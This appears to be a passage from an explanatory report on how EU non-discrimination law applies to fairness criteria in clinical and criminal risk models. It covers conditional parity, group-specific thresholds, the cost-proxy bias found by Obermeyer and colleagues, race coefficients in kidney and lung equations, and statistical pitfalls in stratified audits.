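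Between 2003 and 2008, men who had sex with men accounted for 48% of new HIV infections in France, and their rate of new infections was 200 times that of the heterosexual population. The Court told the French judges to check whether these figures were still reliable and relevant. Even if they were, a permanent ban on blood donation by these men was lawful only if no less onerous method would protect recipients.

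The judges therefore had to decide whether laboratories could detect HIV in donated blood effectively enough, including recent infections that ordinary tests might miss. If not, they had to decide whether a questionnaire and an interview could identify risky behaviour more precisely than membership of the group. A man in a long-term relationship with one partner might present much less risk than the group average. France replaced the permanent ban with a temporary exclusion in 2016, and since 2022 has asked all donors the same questions regardless of the sex of their partners.

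A more dramatic statistic than the one in Wolf can therefore be a weaker justification. The evidence in Wolf was that very few people over 45 had the necessary fitness, whereas in Léger the group's risk was 200 times higher but the vast majority of its members did not have HIV. For the same reason, a developer cannot justify using a protected characteristic merely by showing that it has a large coefficient in the model. The justification also depends on how many members of the group the generalisation describes correctly, and on whether questioning or testing individuals would work better.

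### Why ethnic origin has almost no exceptions

The Racial Equality Directive has no equivalent of the special exception for age. Its exception for occupational requirements covers only work, and the legal scholar Pitt explains that the requirement must concern a characteristic related to the protected ground. A film company might be able to use this exception to cast an actor of a certain ethnic origin, but a bank could not use it to defend its credit scores.

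Kokott thought it would be extremely inappropriate, for example, for health insurers to charge people different premiums because their skin colour was associated with different risks of skin cancer. People have no control over their ethnic origin, and she considered pricing insurance by it incompatible with human dignity and equality. Skin colour does affect the risk of skin cancer, so her objection applies even when the statistics are accurate.

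Age differs from sex and ethnic origin because everyone who lives long enough passes through each age group. A young driver who pays more for insurance will probably pay less later, while a person who pays more because of ethnic origin might do so for life. Kokott also pointed out that age changes naturally but sex does not. This makes some age rules easier to accept, although it does not help someone who loses a job at 65.

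Ethnic categories are also crude. People in the same category may differ greatly in ancestry, income, diet and where they live, but a model that uses the category applies the same average effect to all of them. This is especially dangerous given the history of racial stereotypes, such as the one about Roma residents in CHEZ.

A hospital that wants to use ethnic origin in a model has two arguments left. It could claim that the patients are not in comparable situations, or that it is using ethnic origin to correct a disadvantage.

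### The best rule under conditional parity

Correction can require a model to use the protected characteristic, because the best rule under conditional parity has a separate threshold for each group in each stratum. Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved this, and their proof also applies to the hospital.

Let p be a patient's risk, given everything the hospital knows. Let c be the cost of flagging one patient, measured in heart attacks prevented. If flagging prevents the heart attacks that would otherwise occur, the average value of a rule D is:

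V = E[D × (p − c)]

Flagging a patient adds value only if p is greater than c. Without a fairness constraint, the best rule is therefore to use c as the threshold for everyone. Under conditional parity, the best rule is instead to flag a patient from group a in stratum l when:

p ≥ t(a, l)

The proof begins with one stratum and a fixed share of patients to flag. Conditional parity requires this share to be the same in every group. Within each group, the hospital should flag the patients at highest risk. If it flagged someone with a 6% risk but not someone in the same group with a 9% risk, swapping the two would flag a higher-risk patient without changing the group's flagging rate. The best rule is therefore a risk threshold for each group, and these thresholds usually differ because risk is distributed differently in each group.

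The hospital then has to choose the share. As it flags more patients, the additional ones have lower and lower risks, so the value rises to a single maximum and then falls. The proof assumes that risks vary continuously between 0 and 1, without gaps or clusters at one value. At the maximum, the gain from flagging slightly more patients is zero, which means that the average threshold, weighted by each group's share of the stratum, equals c:

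Σ P(A = a | L = l) × t(a, l) = c

The hospital's high-comorbidity stratum contains 500 patients from group A and 200 from group B. By this equation, if c is 7.5% and the threshold for group A rises to 8%, the threshold for group B must fall to 6.25%. Under parity, the hospital then flags a patient from group B whose risk is 6.5% but not a patient from group A whose risk is 7.8%. Group B's threshold moves further from 7.5% because the smaller group has less weight in the average.

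### The cost in Broward County

In 2017, Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated how much such rules would increase violent crime, using records of 3,377 black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida. They trained a model on all the available information except race to predict whether each defendant would be arrested for a violent crime within two years. They then looked for the thresholds that would prevent the most violent crime while detaining 30% of defendants and satisfying a fairness criterion.

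The only legitimate factor for conditional parity was the number of prior convictions, grouped into four bands. The table compares each rule with a single threshold for everyone. "Low risk" means that the person would have been released under the single threshold.

| Criterion | Share of detainees at low risk | Estimated increase in violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false-positive rates | 14% | 7% |
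| Conditional statistical parity | 10% | 4% |

Conditional parity reduced public safety less than half as much as plain parity did. But applied to all 3,377 people, it would still detain about 100 low-risk defendants and release the same number of higher-risk ones. The drawback of the single threshold was that it detained 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants.

The 4% figure depends on the choice of legitimate factors, and would have been zero if the team had accepted every variable in the model. The outcome is also measured by arrests rather than crimes, so label bias could account for some of the 4%. The calculation leaves out long-term effects, such as what detention does to a defendant's job or family. The figure comes from one county and a fairly simple model, and the equivalent for a hospital could be much higher or lower.

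### Are group thresholds direct discrimination?

The patient from group A with a 7.8% risk would have a strong claim. The hospital refused him extra care but gave it to an equally ill patient at lower risk, and it would have flagged him if he had belonged to group B. Its good intentions would not be a defence. The hospital would need an exception unless it could show that the two patients were not in comparable situations.

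Different thresholds are easier to defend when they correct a measurement error. Suppose the hospital's records miss some heart attacks in group B, so the model underestimates the risk of high-comorbidity patients in that group by 1.75 percentage points. An estimate of 6.25% then represents a true risk of 8%, so thresholds of 8% for group A and 6.25% for group B apply the same standard to everyone's true risk. The hospital would need good evidence of the error, but a patient from group A could hardly say that it had treated him worse than someone with the same need.

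Legal scholars disagree about how far this argument can go. Weerts and colleagues write that decision-makers must exclude protected characteristics from any process that EU non-discrimination law covers. Sargeant and Magnusson find no general ban in UK law on knowing or considering a characteristic. They think a model might avoid direct discrimination if the characteristic makes it more accurate without leading to less favourable treatment, but add that there is no legal guidance on this. Their reading fits the EU directives better, because the directives define direct discrimination by how someone is treated. It may not help much when places are limited, since moving one patient up the list moves another down.

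A single threshold does not guarantee equal treatment either. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine an official who wants to release every white defendant. A fifth of black defendants and a fifth of white defendants will reoffend, and the official detains anyone whose estimated risk is above 30%. His algorithm uses information about black defendants to give them risks of 10%, 20% or 40%, but ignores the same information about white defendants and gives them all 20%. The scores match the actual reoffending rates and everyone faces the same threshold, yet he detains only black defendants. A court should therefore look at how a developer built the score as well as the threshold.

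### Are they lawful positive action?

The Racial Equality Directive's other exception, positive action, lets member states prevent or compensate for disadvantages linked to ethnic origin "with a view to ensuring full equality in practice". A hospital would probably need a basis in national law to justify its own thresholds as positive action.

The Court of Justice set its main limits on preferential treatment in cases about hiring women. In Kalanke (1995), it rejected a rule in the German state of Bremen that automatically gave women priority over equally qualified men in jobs where women were under-represented. In Marschall (1997), it accepted a similar rule from North Rhine-Westphalia because an employer could still choose a man for reasons specific to him. In Abrahamsson (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that required universities to appoint a sufficiently qualified woman over a better-qualified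 man, unless the difference in their qualifications was very large.

If medical need in a clinic corresponds to merit in hiring, group thresholds look most like the Swedish rule, because they automatically prefer some patients with less need to others with more, without anyone considering the individual case. A rule that gave group B priority only when two patients had the same risk, and let a doctor override that priority, would be closer to Marschall. But it would be much less likely to achieve conditional parity, because few patients have exactly the same risk.

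These rulings concern sex and employment, and the Court has given much less guidance on ethnic origin or healthcare. Lommers (2002) suggests that the Court may be somewhat more flexible about benefits other than jobs. The Court allowed a Dutch ministry to reserve subsidised nursery places for its female staff, who had difficulty finding childcare, but only if men who cared for their children alone had access on the same terms. A hospital that relied on this judgment would presumably have to make a similar exception for patients in group A with exceptional needs.

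Positive action also requires that the measure help the disadvantaged group, and conditional parity does not ensure this. Suppose group B has had worse access to care, and its high-comorbidity patients are at higher risk than those in group A. Flagging both groups' high-comorbidity patients at equal rates then requires a higher risk threshold for group B, such as 8.75% against 7% for group A. The hospital would turn away a group B patient with an 8% risk but accept a group A patient with a 7% risk, and it could not defend this as compensation for group B's disadvantage.

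## Can comorbidity or biological difference justify different clinical risk estimates?

Comorbidity can often justify different average risk estimates for two groups if the hospital measures illness equally well in both. Physical differences between men and women can sometimes do so too, because EU law expressly allows for them in healthcare. Using ethnic origin is much harder to defend, even when it makes the estimate more accurate.

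### Illness as a legitimate factor

Comorbidity belongs in a clinical model because it predicts outcomes, and some illnesses are more common in some groups. *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation* (Huisman, Vosters and colleagues, 2026) analysed data on 21,617 adults in Amsterdam. High blood pressure affected 53% of participants of Ghanaian origin and 46% of African Surinamese participants, compared with 26% of the other participants, who were of Dutch, South-Asian Surinamese, Turkish or Moroccan origin and slightly younger on average. The study's staff measured everyone's blood pressure, so the gap can't simply be the result of doctors overlooking the condition in some groups. A hospital with similar evidence about its own patients could explain why a heart model flags more of those with Ghanaian backgrounds.

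Poor care can also cause illness. Suppose doctors treated group B's diabetes badly for years, and many of these patients now have kidney and heart disease as well. If a heart clinic's model gives patients with comorbidities higher priority, it partly makes up for the earlier neglect. Comorbidity can have the opposite effect in organ transplantation. *Allocating organs through algorithms and equitable access to transplantation* (Lebret, 2023) describes models that predict how likely a transplant is to succeed. If extra illnesses lower that prediction, the neglect harms the same patients twice. Both models satisfy conditional parity when comorbidity is the legitimate factor.

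Even a widely used measure of severity can be a poor choice of factor. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* (Grote and Keeling, 2022) discusses research by Emma Pierson and colleagues on the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, which doctors use to rate arthritis on knee X-rays and decide who needs surgery. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than white patients, and the gap is only slightly smaller between patients with the same grade. Pierson's team trained a model to predict patients' reported pain from the X-rays, and its scores accounted for much more of the gap than the grade did. The X-rays apparently contained signs of painful damage that the grade misses, perhaps because the grade's developers worked with a white British population.

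A hospital that operated at equal rates on patients with the same grade would satisfy conditional statistical parity but leave Black patients in more pain. The hospital could instead use the model's score as the legitimate factor, but nobody knows which features of the knee the score depends on.

A comorbidity may also itself be a protected characteristic. In HK Danmark (2013), the Court of Justice held that an illness can be a disability under the Employment Equality Directive if it causes a long-term limitation that may hinder someone's participation in working life. An employer that uses a model to screen out applicants with heart failure therefore can't defend the model merely by calling heart failure a legitimate factor.

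That directive does not cover medical treatment, but Lebret describes sources of protection besides the EU Charter. The European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU court, has extended the European Convention's ban on discrimination to disability and medical conditions, but it leaves states considerable freedom in allocating scarce medical resources. If a disabled patient challenges a model, comparing only patients with the same illness may be of no use to the court, because all of them may be disabled.

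### When cost stood for illness

The best evidence for conditioning on illness comes from the American algorithm that used the cost of care to estimate need. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined its scores for primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, comparing 6,079 patients who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified as white.

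The hospital used the scores to choose patients for a programme that offered dedicated nurses and extra appointments. It automatically identified anyone above the 97th percentile for enrolment and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict how much each patient's care would cost the following year.

A plain parity test would not have revealed a disadvantage to Black patients. They made up 12% of the sample but 17.7% of the patients above the 97th percentile. If the patients above that cutoff were the top 3% of the sample, the algorithm selected about 4.5% of Black patients and 2.8% of white patients, so an auditor might have concluded that it favoured Black patients.

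The problem became visible once the team looked at illness.

| Comparison | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, but Black patients with the same score were sicker. Counting diagnosed conditions could miss illness in Black patients because they made fewer outpatient visits, so the team also checked laboratory results and blood pressure. At the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

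Black patients' care cost $1,801 less a year than that of white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Even among patients with the same specific illnesses, the difference was $1,144. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulties with transport, work and childcare, lower trust in the health system, and discrimination by doctors. A model that predicted costs accurately would therefore underestimate Black patients' needs.

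Most of the team's comparisons were between patients with equal scores, whereas conditional parity compares equally ill patients. Since the scores tracked cost and equally ill Black patients cost less, they would tend to receive lower scores. A test with illness as the legitimate factor could detect this difference, but one with past spending as the factor would probably have missed it.

The team simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. This raised the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

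They then trained three new models the same way, again without race, each to predict a different outcome. The table covers patients above the 97th percentile of each model's scores.

| Outcome predicted | Black share of patients selected | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
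| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the Black share of the patients selected and identified more of the illness. In an EU court, this result would make it very hard to argue that a cost model was needed to identify the sickest patients. A hospital that really aimed to find expensive patients would have a better statistical case, but it would have to explain why that aim should decide who gets extra nursing.

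The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. When the manufacturer and the researchers trained the algorithm to predict a mixture of health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. Doctors had corrected very little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% that would have been Black if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

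### Physical differences between men and women

Under recital 12 of *Council Directive 2004/113/EC* (Council of the European Union, 2004), differences in care that result from physical differences between men and women are not discrimination because they "do not relate to comparable situations".

This is separate from justifying a difference in treatment. Under recital 16 and Article 4(5), a provider may offer a service exclusively or primarily to one sex if this is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim, such as protecting victims of sex-related violence. A women's shelter must therefore justify treating men less favourably, but a hospital that offers prostate checks only to men does not have to show that excluding women is necessary, because women have no prostate.

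The distinction matters for risk models because Article 4(5) concerns services for one sex and does not obviously cover a service that is open to everyone but calculates men's and women's risks differently. If recital 12 does not apply either, a hospital has few defences against a claim of direct sex discrimination.

Recital 12 can help judges interpret the directive, but the Court of Justice has held that a recital cannot override a directive's articles. The recital also covers a difference in care only if it results from a physical difference between men and women. A hospital could not rely on women's anatomy to explain why they wait longer for a heart scan unless it could show how their anatomy causes the longer wait.

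SCORE2, the European model for predicting the risk of heart attacks and strokes, is a harder case. According to *SCORE2 risk prediction algorithms* (2021), its developers used data on 677,684 people from 13 countries, 30,121 of whom had a cardiovascular event. They built separate models for men and women, using age, smoking, blood pressure and two measures of cholesterol, then adjusted the models for four risk regions. Researchers have since validated SCORE2 on more than 1.1 million people in 15 countries, according to *Cardiovascular Risk Assessment and Lipid-Lowering Therapy Recommendations in Primary Prevention* (2025).

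The developers' example is a 50-year-old smoker with a systolic blood pressure of 140 mmHg, total cholesterol of 5.5 mmol/L and HDL cholesterol of 1.3 mmol/L. *SCORE2 risk prediction algorithms* gives these ten-year risks:

| Region | Man | Woman |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk countries | 5.9% | 4.2% |
| Very high-risk countries | 14.0% | 13.7% |

For people aged 50 to 69, European guidelines classify a risk of 5% or more as high. In a low-risk country, the man therefore counts as high risk and the woman does not, although their other recorded factors are the same. If those factors are the legitimate ones, SCORE2 fails conditional parity here. A model that ignored sex might give both of them about 5%. It would pass the test but underestimate his risk and overestimate hers.

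Men and women differ biologically in ways that affect heart disease, for example in their hormones. But the man's risk is 40% higher than the woman's in low-risk countries and only 2% higher in very high-risk ones. Biological differences between the sexes can hardly vary that much between regions, so the sex-specific estimates probably also reflect differences in work, past smoking or medical care. The Court of Justice has not yet decided whether recital 12 covers a model that combines physical and social causes.

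A hospital could also argue that the woman is not worse off, because she avoids a drug she is less likely to need and would receive it at the same risk level as a man. This is a much better argument than the one insurers lost in Test-Achats, where accurate statistics made one sex pay more. But it depends on accurate estimates. If doctors miss more heart disease in women than in men, the model may underestimate women's risk and they may get too little treatment.

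SCORE2 also does not meet Matos and colleagues' condition for conditional parity, that the legitimate factor and the protected characteristic should not interact. Its separate models for men and women allow smoking or cholesterol to have a different effect in each sex. A hospital that expects such differences should not use equal flagging rates as its main test.

### The race coefficient in kidney medicine

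The Racial Equality Directive has no equivalent of recital 12, and its preamble rejects theories of separate human races. A hospital arguing that patients of different ethnic origins are not in comparable situations could not cite any wording about healthcare in the directive.

For years, doctors openly used ethnic origin when assessing kidney function. The glomerular filtration rate is how fast the kidneys clean the blood. Measuring it directly is slow, so doctors usually estimate it from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle. A result below 60 millilitres per minute, adjusted to a standard body size, suggests chronic kidney disease if it lasts more than three months.

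In American studies, Black participants had more creatinine in their blood on average than other participants with the same measured kidney function. The Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration's 2009 equation (CKD-EPI) therefore multiplied Black patients' estimated kidney function by 1.159. If a white patient's estimate was 18, a Black patient of the same age and sex with the same creatinine level got 20.9. American patients can start accruing time on the transplant waiting list when their estimate is 20 or below, so only the white patient could do so.

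In 2020, American kidney organisations set up a task force on the race coefficient. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (2026) reports that some experts considered removing race an unscientific concession to campaigners, while others thought it was unscientific to treat race as a yes-or-no variable that ignored ancestry and social conditions. The task force recommended removing the coefficient in 2021, and the national transplant network made the new CKD-EPI equation compulsory for transplant candidates in July 2022. From January 2023, the network also required hospitals to restore waiting time that Black candidates had lost because of the old calculation.

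The new equation did not remove the errors. Lesley Inker and colleagues, who developed it, compared estimates with measured kidney function in a 2021 *New England Journal of Medicine* paper. The table shows the typical error, where negative values are underestimates.

| Creatinine equation | Black participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with the race coefficient | +3.7 | +0.5 |
| 2009, without the coefficient | −7.1 | +0.5 |
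| 2021, without race | −3.6 | +3.9 |

The 2021 equation satisfies conditional parity if age, sex and creatinine are the legitimate factors, because people who share them get the same result. But it does so by underestimating one group's kidney function and overestimating the other's. The gap between the groups' errors is 7.5, compared with 3.2 under the old equation. Someone who thinks fairness means equal errors could reasonably prefer the old equation, with its race coefficient.

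A lower result can help or harm a patient, depending on the decision. It can lead to earlier treatment and placement on the transplant list, which is why critics blamed the coefficient for delaying Black patients' care. It can also lead doctors to reduce a dose of chemotherapy, withhold a drug or reject a willing kidney donor. The reform therefore helped some Black patients and may have harmed others.

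### Who gains in Europe?

The American debate applies only partly to Europe. According to *Impact of switching from the CKD-EPI2009 to the EKFC equation* (2025), European databases often contain no information on race, and laboratories have been reporting the 2009 equation without the race coefficient. The 2021 equation is also less accurate for non-Black people, who make up most of Europe's population.

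Data from Amsterdam show why the starting point matters. Huisman and colleagues counted how many participants had an estimated filtration rate below 60 under each equation.

| Equation | Ghanaian (2,339) | African Surinamese (4,151) | Other groups (15,127) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, with the race coefficient | 32 (1.4%) | 56 (1.3%) | 176 (1.2%) |
| 2009, without the coefficient | 95 (4.1%) | 147 (3.5%) | 176 (1.2%) |
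| 2021, without race | 67 (2.9%) | 97 (2.3%) | 125 (0.8%) |

After switching to the 2021 equation, a laboratory that had applied the coefficient would find about twice as many Ghanaian patients with low results. A laboratory that had left it out, as many in Europe do, would find about 30% fewer. The same reform could therefore increase the number of Black patients in kidney care in one country and reduce it in another.

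Huisman and colleagues conclude that the 2009 and 2021 equations are clinically interchangeable and recommend the race-free one as equitable. The two equations agreed on whether a person had chronic kidney disease about 99% of the time in every group, but most of those diagnoses depended on protein in the urine, which neither equation affects. Predicted heart risk hardly changed either. For Ghanaian participants aged 50 to 69, the median risk with kidney disease included rose from 1.69% to 1.71%. Participants were 44 years old on average, and few had poor kidney function. The team did not measure filtration directly, so they cannot tell which equation was right about the people who were reclassified.

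The European Kidney Function Consortium (EKFC) took a different approach. Its equation divides a patient's creatinine by Q, the typical level in healthy people from the relevant population. For an adult over 40 whose creatinine is above Q:

estimated filtration rate = 107.3 × (creatinine ÷ Q)^−1.132 × 0.990^(age − 40)

*Disparities in chronic kidney disease burden estimates* (2025) reports that this equation is more accurate and less biased, partly because it does not assume that kidney function declines before the age of 40. But the data used to develop the first version included no Black patients (*GFR Evaluation Among Patients with Cancer*, 2026). Later work included Black participants from France, Ivory Coast and Congo (*Evaluation of race-free eGFR equations in individuals of different ethnicity*, 2025).

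Doctors who want more accurate results can choose a separate Q for Black patients. This can bring the race coefficient back under another name, because under the formula a Q that is 10% higher raises the estimate by about 11%. A hospital in Paris that chooses Q according to each patient's ethnic origin treats patients differently because of that origin, whereas a laboratory in Abidjan that uses a local Q for all its patients does not.

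### Measuring the cause instead of the group

Ethnic origin was useful in the kidney equation only because it was a proxy for something else that affects creatinine. Researchers often suggested muscle mass, although the evidence for this was weak. Whatever the cause, it varies greatly within each group. Suppose the correct adjustment for Black patients averages 10% but ranges from 0% to 20%. A coefficient of 1.10 would then be wrong by up to 10 percentage points for individual patients. It also makes no adjustment for a very muscular white patient, whose creatinine may be high for the same reason.

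Cystatin C avoids much of this problem because nearly all cells produce this protein, so its level in the blood depends less on muscle. *GFR Evaluation Among Patients with Cancer* reports that the 2021 equations combining creatinine and cystatin C were more accurate and left smaller differences between Black and other participants. The EKFC's cystatin C equation uses neither race nor sex, so it also avoids the question of what recital 12 covers.

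A hospital that applies a race coefficient treats a patient differently because of ethnic origin. If it measures cystatin C instead, it responds to a fact about that patient's own blood. Any claim based on remaining average differences between groups would then more naturally be one of indirect discrimination, which the hospital can try to justify.

A race-free equation could also lead to a discrimination claim. If a hospital uses only creatinine and this systematically underestimates Black patients' kidney function, those patients could argue that a neutral rule puts them at a particular disadvantage. The hospital would then have to explain why it did not use cystatin C. Cost might be a reasonable answer for routine screening, but much less so for a decision about chemotherapy or a transplant.

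Cystatin C has weaknesses too, because inflammation, obesity, smoking, thyroid disease and steroids can change its level, and some of these are more common in some groups. A hospital still needs to compare its estimates with measured kidney function in each group.

### Race-neutral lung function

Doctors test lungs by measuring how much air a patient can blow out, then compare the result with the value expected for a healthy person of the same age, height and sex. The Global Lung Function Initiative's 2012 equations also used ethnic group. They were based on data from more than 74,000 healthy non-smokers, of whom only about 3,500 were African American. Expected values were lower for Black people than for white people, so the same result looked healthier for a Black patient than for a white patient.

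Suppose the expected volume is 4.0 litres for a white man and 3.4 litres for a Black man of the same age and height. If both blow out 3.1 litres, the white man reaches 78% of his expected value and the Black man 91%. As a result, the white man might qualify for further tests when the Black man does not.

In 2022 the Global Lung Function Initiative recalculated its equations for predicting normal lung function without ethnic group, weighting the data so that each group counted equally. The American Thoracic Society recommended this approach in 2023. Defenders of the old equations point out that lung function differed between groups even among healthy non-smokers, and warn that a single standard may label healthy Black people as ill. Critics reply that poverty, pollution and poor childhood nutrition also reduce lung capacity, so the old equations may have treated damage from these causes as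 normal.

In a 2024 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, James Diao and colleagues estimated the effects in the United States. Under the new equations, diagnoses of one type of lung impairment, in which the airways are not blocked, would rise by 141% among Black people and fall by 69% among white people. Annual disability payments would increase by more than $1 billion for Black veterans and decrease by about $500 million for white veterans. However, a worse test result can disqualify someone from firefighting or make a surgeon less willing to remove a lung tumour. The old and new equations predicted symptoms and deaths about equally well, which weakens the argument that accuracy requires ethnic categories.

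Lung function testing has no equivalent of cystatin C. Sitting height accounts for only part of the difference in lung function between groups, because people of the same height can have longer legs and a shorter chest. Doctors can also rely more on changes in a patient's own results over time, which depend less on the choice of reference group.

### Calibration and net benefit

Parity tests cannot show whether these estimates are right. Matos and colleagues therefore recommend also checking performance in each group, using calibration plots and, where the clinical purpose is clear, a measure called net benefit.

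A model is calibrated if its estimates match what happens. For every estimate s and every group a:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = s

In each group, about 20% of patients with an estimated risk of 20% should go on to have a heart attack. Matos and colleagues want a separate calibration plot for each group because overestimates and underestimates can cancel out in a single average. The plots also have to show the right outcome. The American algorithm was well calibrated for cost in both racial groups but badly calibrated for illness.

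Calibration alone is not enough. If the hospital gave every patient in group B the group's average risk of 12%, its estimates would be perfectly calibrated, but at a threshold of 20% it would flag none of them. The review therefore also measures ranking with AUROC, the probability that the model gives a higher estimate to a random patient who will have a heart attack than to a random patient who will not. But AUROC does not detect estimates that are all too low by the same proportion. Halving every estimate in group B would leave it unchanged, but a patient whose estimate fell from 24% to 12% would lose a place in the clinic.

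Net benefit measures whether acting on the model does more good than harm. For each group:

net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × w

Sensitivity is the share of future heart-attack patients whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of other patients whom it does not flag. Prevalence is the share of the group who will have a heart attack. The weight w is the odds at the decision threshold. At a 20% threshold, w is 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25, so the hospital accepts four unnecessary referrals to catch one future heart attack.

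Under the assumptions used earlier for the hospital's original model, each group of 1,000 patients has these results:

| Per 1,000 patients | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Future heart-attack patients | 225 | 120 |
| Correctly flagged | 192 | 91 |
| Wrongly flagged | 158 | 109 |
| Net benefit at a 20% threshold | 152.5 | 64 |
| Net benefit as a share of the maximum | 68% | 53% |

Group B has a lower net benefit partly because fewer of its members will have a heart attack, and Matos and colleagues accept such differences as normal. But a perfect model would have a net benefit of 225 in group A and 120 in group B, and the real model achieves a smaller share of that maximum in group B, partly because it often misses heart attacks among patients with low comorbidity. The hospital should look for better predictors for these patients, even though its model satisfies conditional parity exactly.

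Forcing groups' risk estimates to match can make care worse. Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020), in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, trained models on 25 combinations of medical database, outcome and protected characteristic. When they penalised differences between the groups' predictions, several measures of performance almost always deteriorated within the groups, while the effect on calibration varied. They tested plain parity and versions conditional on the true outcome, so their results do not show what would happen if parity were conditional on comorbidity. The results are still a good reason to check a model's performance in each group before and after imposing any form of parity.

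Removing a protected characteristic from a model can also do harm. Matos and colleagues cite an American study of glaucoma surgery in which leaving out the sensitive attributes increased a measure of the disparity between men and women from 0.038 to 0.134. They also describe research by Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues, who used data on 477,558 people in Britain to predict type 2 diabetes within five years. Doctors would refer anyone with a risk of 15% or more to a programme on diet and exercise. Adding ethnic origin to the model increased the net benefit for Asian and Black participants.

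This is probably the strongest evidence for using ethnic origin, because the gain went to minority patients. Relying on it would still be risky for an EU hospital, since the Racial Equality Directive has no exception for accuracy. A white patient with an estimate just below 15% could complain that the hospital would have referred him if he had been Asian. The hospital might answer that his lower risk puts him in a different situation, but no EU ruling settles whether a group average can establish that. It would be safer to offer a blood-sugar test to everyone near the threshold, whatever their ethnic origin. That would cost more than asking about ethnic origin, but it would give the doctor information about the patient's own health.

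## What goes wrong when there are many conditioning factors?

The more illnesses a hospital accepts as legitimate factors, the fewer patients it has to compare in each stratum. Ten illnesses, each present or absent, make 2¹⁰ = 1,024 strata. If 10,000 patients were spread evenly, each stratum would have about ten, or five from each of two equally sized groups.

Even much larger strata give imprecise results. With n patients from each group and a flagging rate near r, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the groups is about:

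1.96 × √(2r(1 − r)/n)

With 100 patients per group and a flag rate of about 20%, the margin of error for the difference between the groups' flag rates is 11 percentage points. If the hospital flagged 25% of group A and 15% of group B, the difference could still be due to chance. Reducing the margin to 5 points would require 492 patients from each group in every stratum, or about a million patients across all 1,024 strata. In Royal Copenhagen, the Court of Justice required groups large enough to rule out chance, and few strata with only 100 patients per group would meet that requirement.

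### Patients with nobody to compare

Real patients are not spread evenly. Suppose each of the ten illnesses affects 10% of patients, independently of the others.

| Number of illnesses | Strata | Patients in total | Average per stratum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3,487 | 3,487 |
| One | 10 | 3,874 | 387 |
| Two | 45 | 1,937 | 43 |
| Three | 120 | 574 | 4.8 |
| Four or more | 848 | 128 | 0.15 |

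The hospital has plenty of data on healthy patients and almost none on the sickest, who need the heart clinic most. Illnesses tend to occur together, so some of these strata would contain patients, but many would stay empty.

A comparison also needs overlap: each stratum must contain members of both groups. Suppose group B makes up a tenth of the patients and has the same pattern of illness as group A. About 62% of group A's patients with three illnesses would then have no counterpart in group B, as would about 95% of those with exactly four. An auditor has to leave these patients out because group B has no rate to compare with theirs. The audit then covers a healthier population than the model serves, and a model that neglected the sickest members of group B could pass.

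Continuous factors make this worse. Ghassemi and colleagues point out that no two people in a finite sample have exactly the same value of a truly continuous factor, so the groups don't overlap and nobody can estimate the disparity without first sorting people into bins.

### One table, several verdicts

With many strata, an auditor also has to combine the results into one figure. How the auditor combines them can change the audit's conclusion, even with only two strata. Here is another invented model for the heart clinic.

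| Comorbidity | Group A: patients | Group A: flagged | Group B: patients | Group B: flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50 | 30 (60%) | 50 | 15 (30%) |
| Low | 150 | 15 (10%) | 150 | 30 (20%) |
| All | 200 | 45 (22.5%) | 200 | 45 (22.5%) |

The model favours group A among the sickest patients and group B among the rest.

| Summary | Result |
|---|---|
| Largest gap in any stratum | 30 points |
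| Average gap, counting both strata equally | 10 points in favour of group A |
| Average gap, weighted by number of patients | 0 |
| Average size of the gap, ignoring its direction, weighted by number of patients | 15 points |
| Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test | Statistic 0, p = 1 |

The Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test, which dates from the 1950s, is the standard way to test for an association across several strata. In each stratum it compares the number of group A patients whom the model flagged with the number expected if group made no difference. It then adds up these differences, squares the total and divides by its variance V:

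[Σ (n_A n_B / N)(r_A − r_B)]² / V

Here n_A and n_B are the numbers of patients from each group in a stratum, N is their sum, and r_A and r_B are the flagging rates. The high stratum contributes 25 × 0.3 = 7.5 and the low stratum 75 × (−0.1) = −7.5, so the total is zero. But if the auditor tests the strata separately, the p-values are about 0.003 and 0.015, so chance is a poor explanation for either gap.

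The test has an advantage when strata are small, because it pools weak evidence across them. If 10,000 patients fall into strata with five from each group, no single stratum is informative, but the margin of error on the average gap is only about 1.6 percentage points, so a consistent gap of 5 points would be easy to detect. The formula also gives no weight to a stratum that contains only one group, since n_A or n_B is then zero.

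Summaries that ignore direction have the opposite weakness, because they can show gaps even when the model is fair. Suppose a perfectly fair model flags 20% of patients in every stratum. With five patients from each group in each of the 1,024 strata, chance alone would produce an average gap size of 19 points, and about five strata would show a gap of 80 points or more. An auditor who uses such a summary therefore has to compare it with the value expected by chance.

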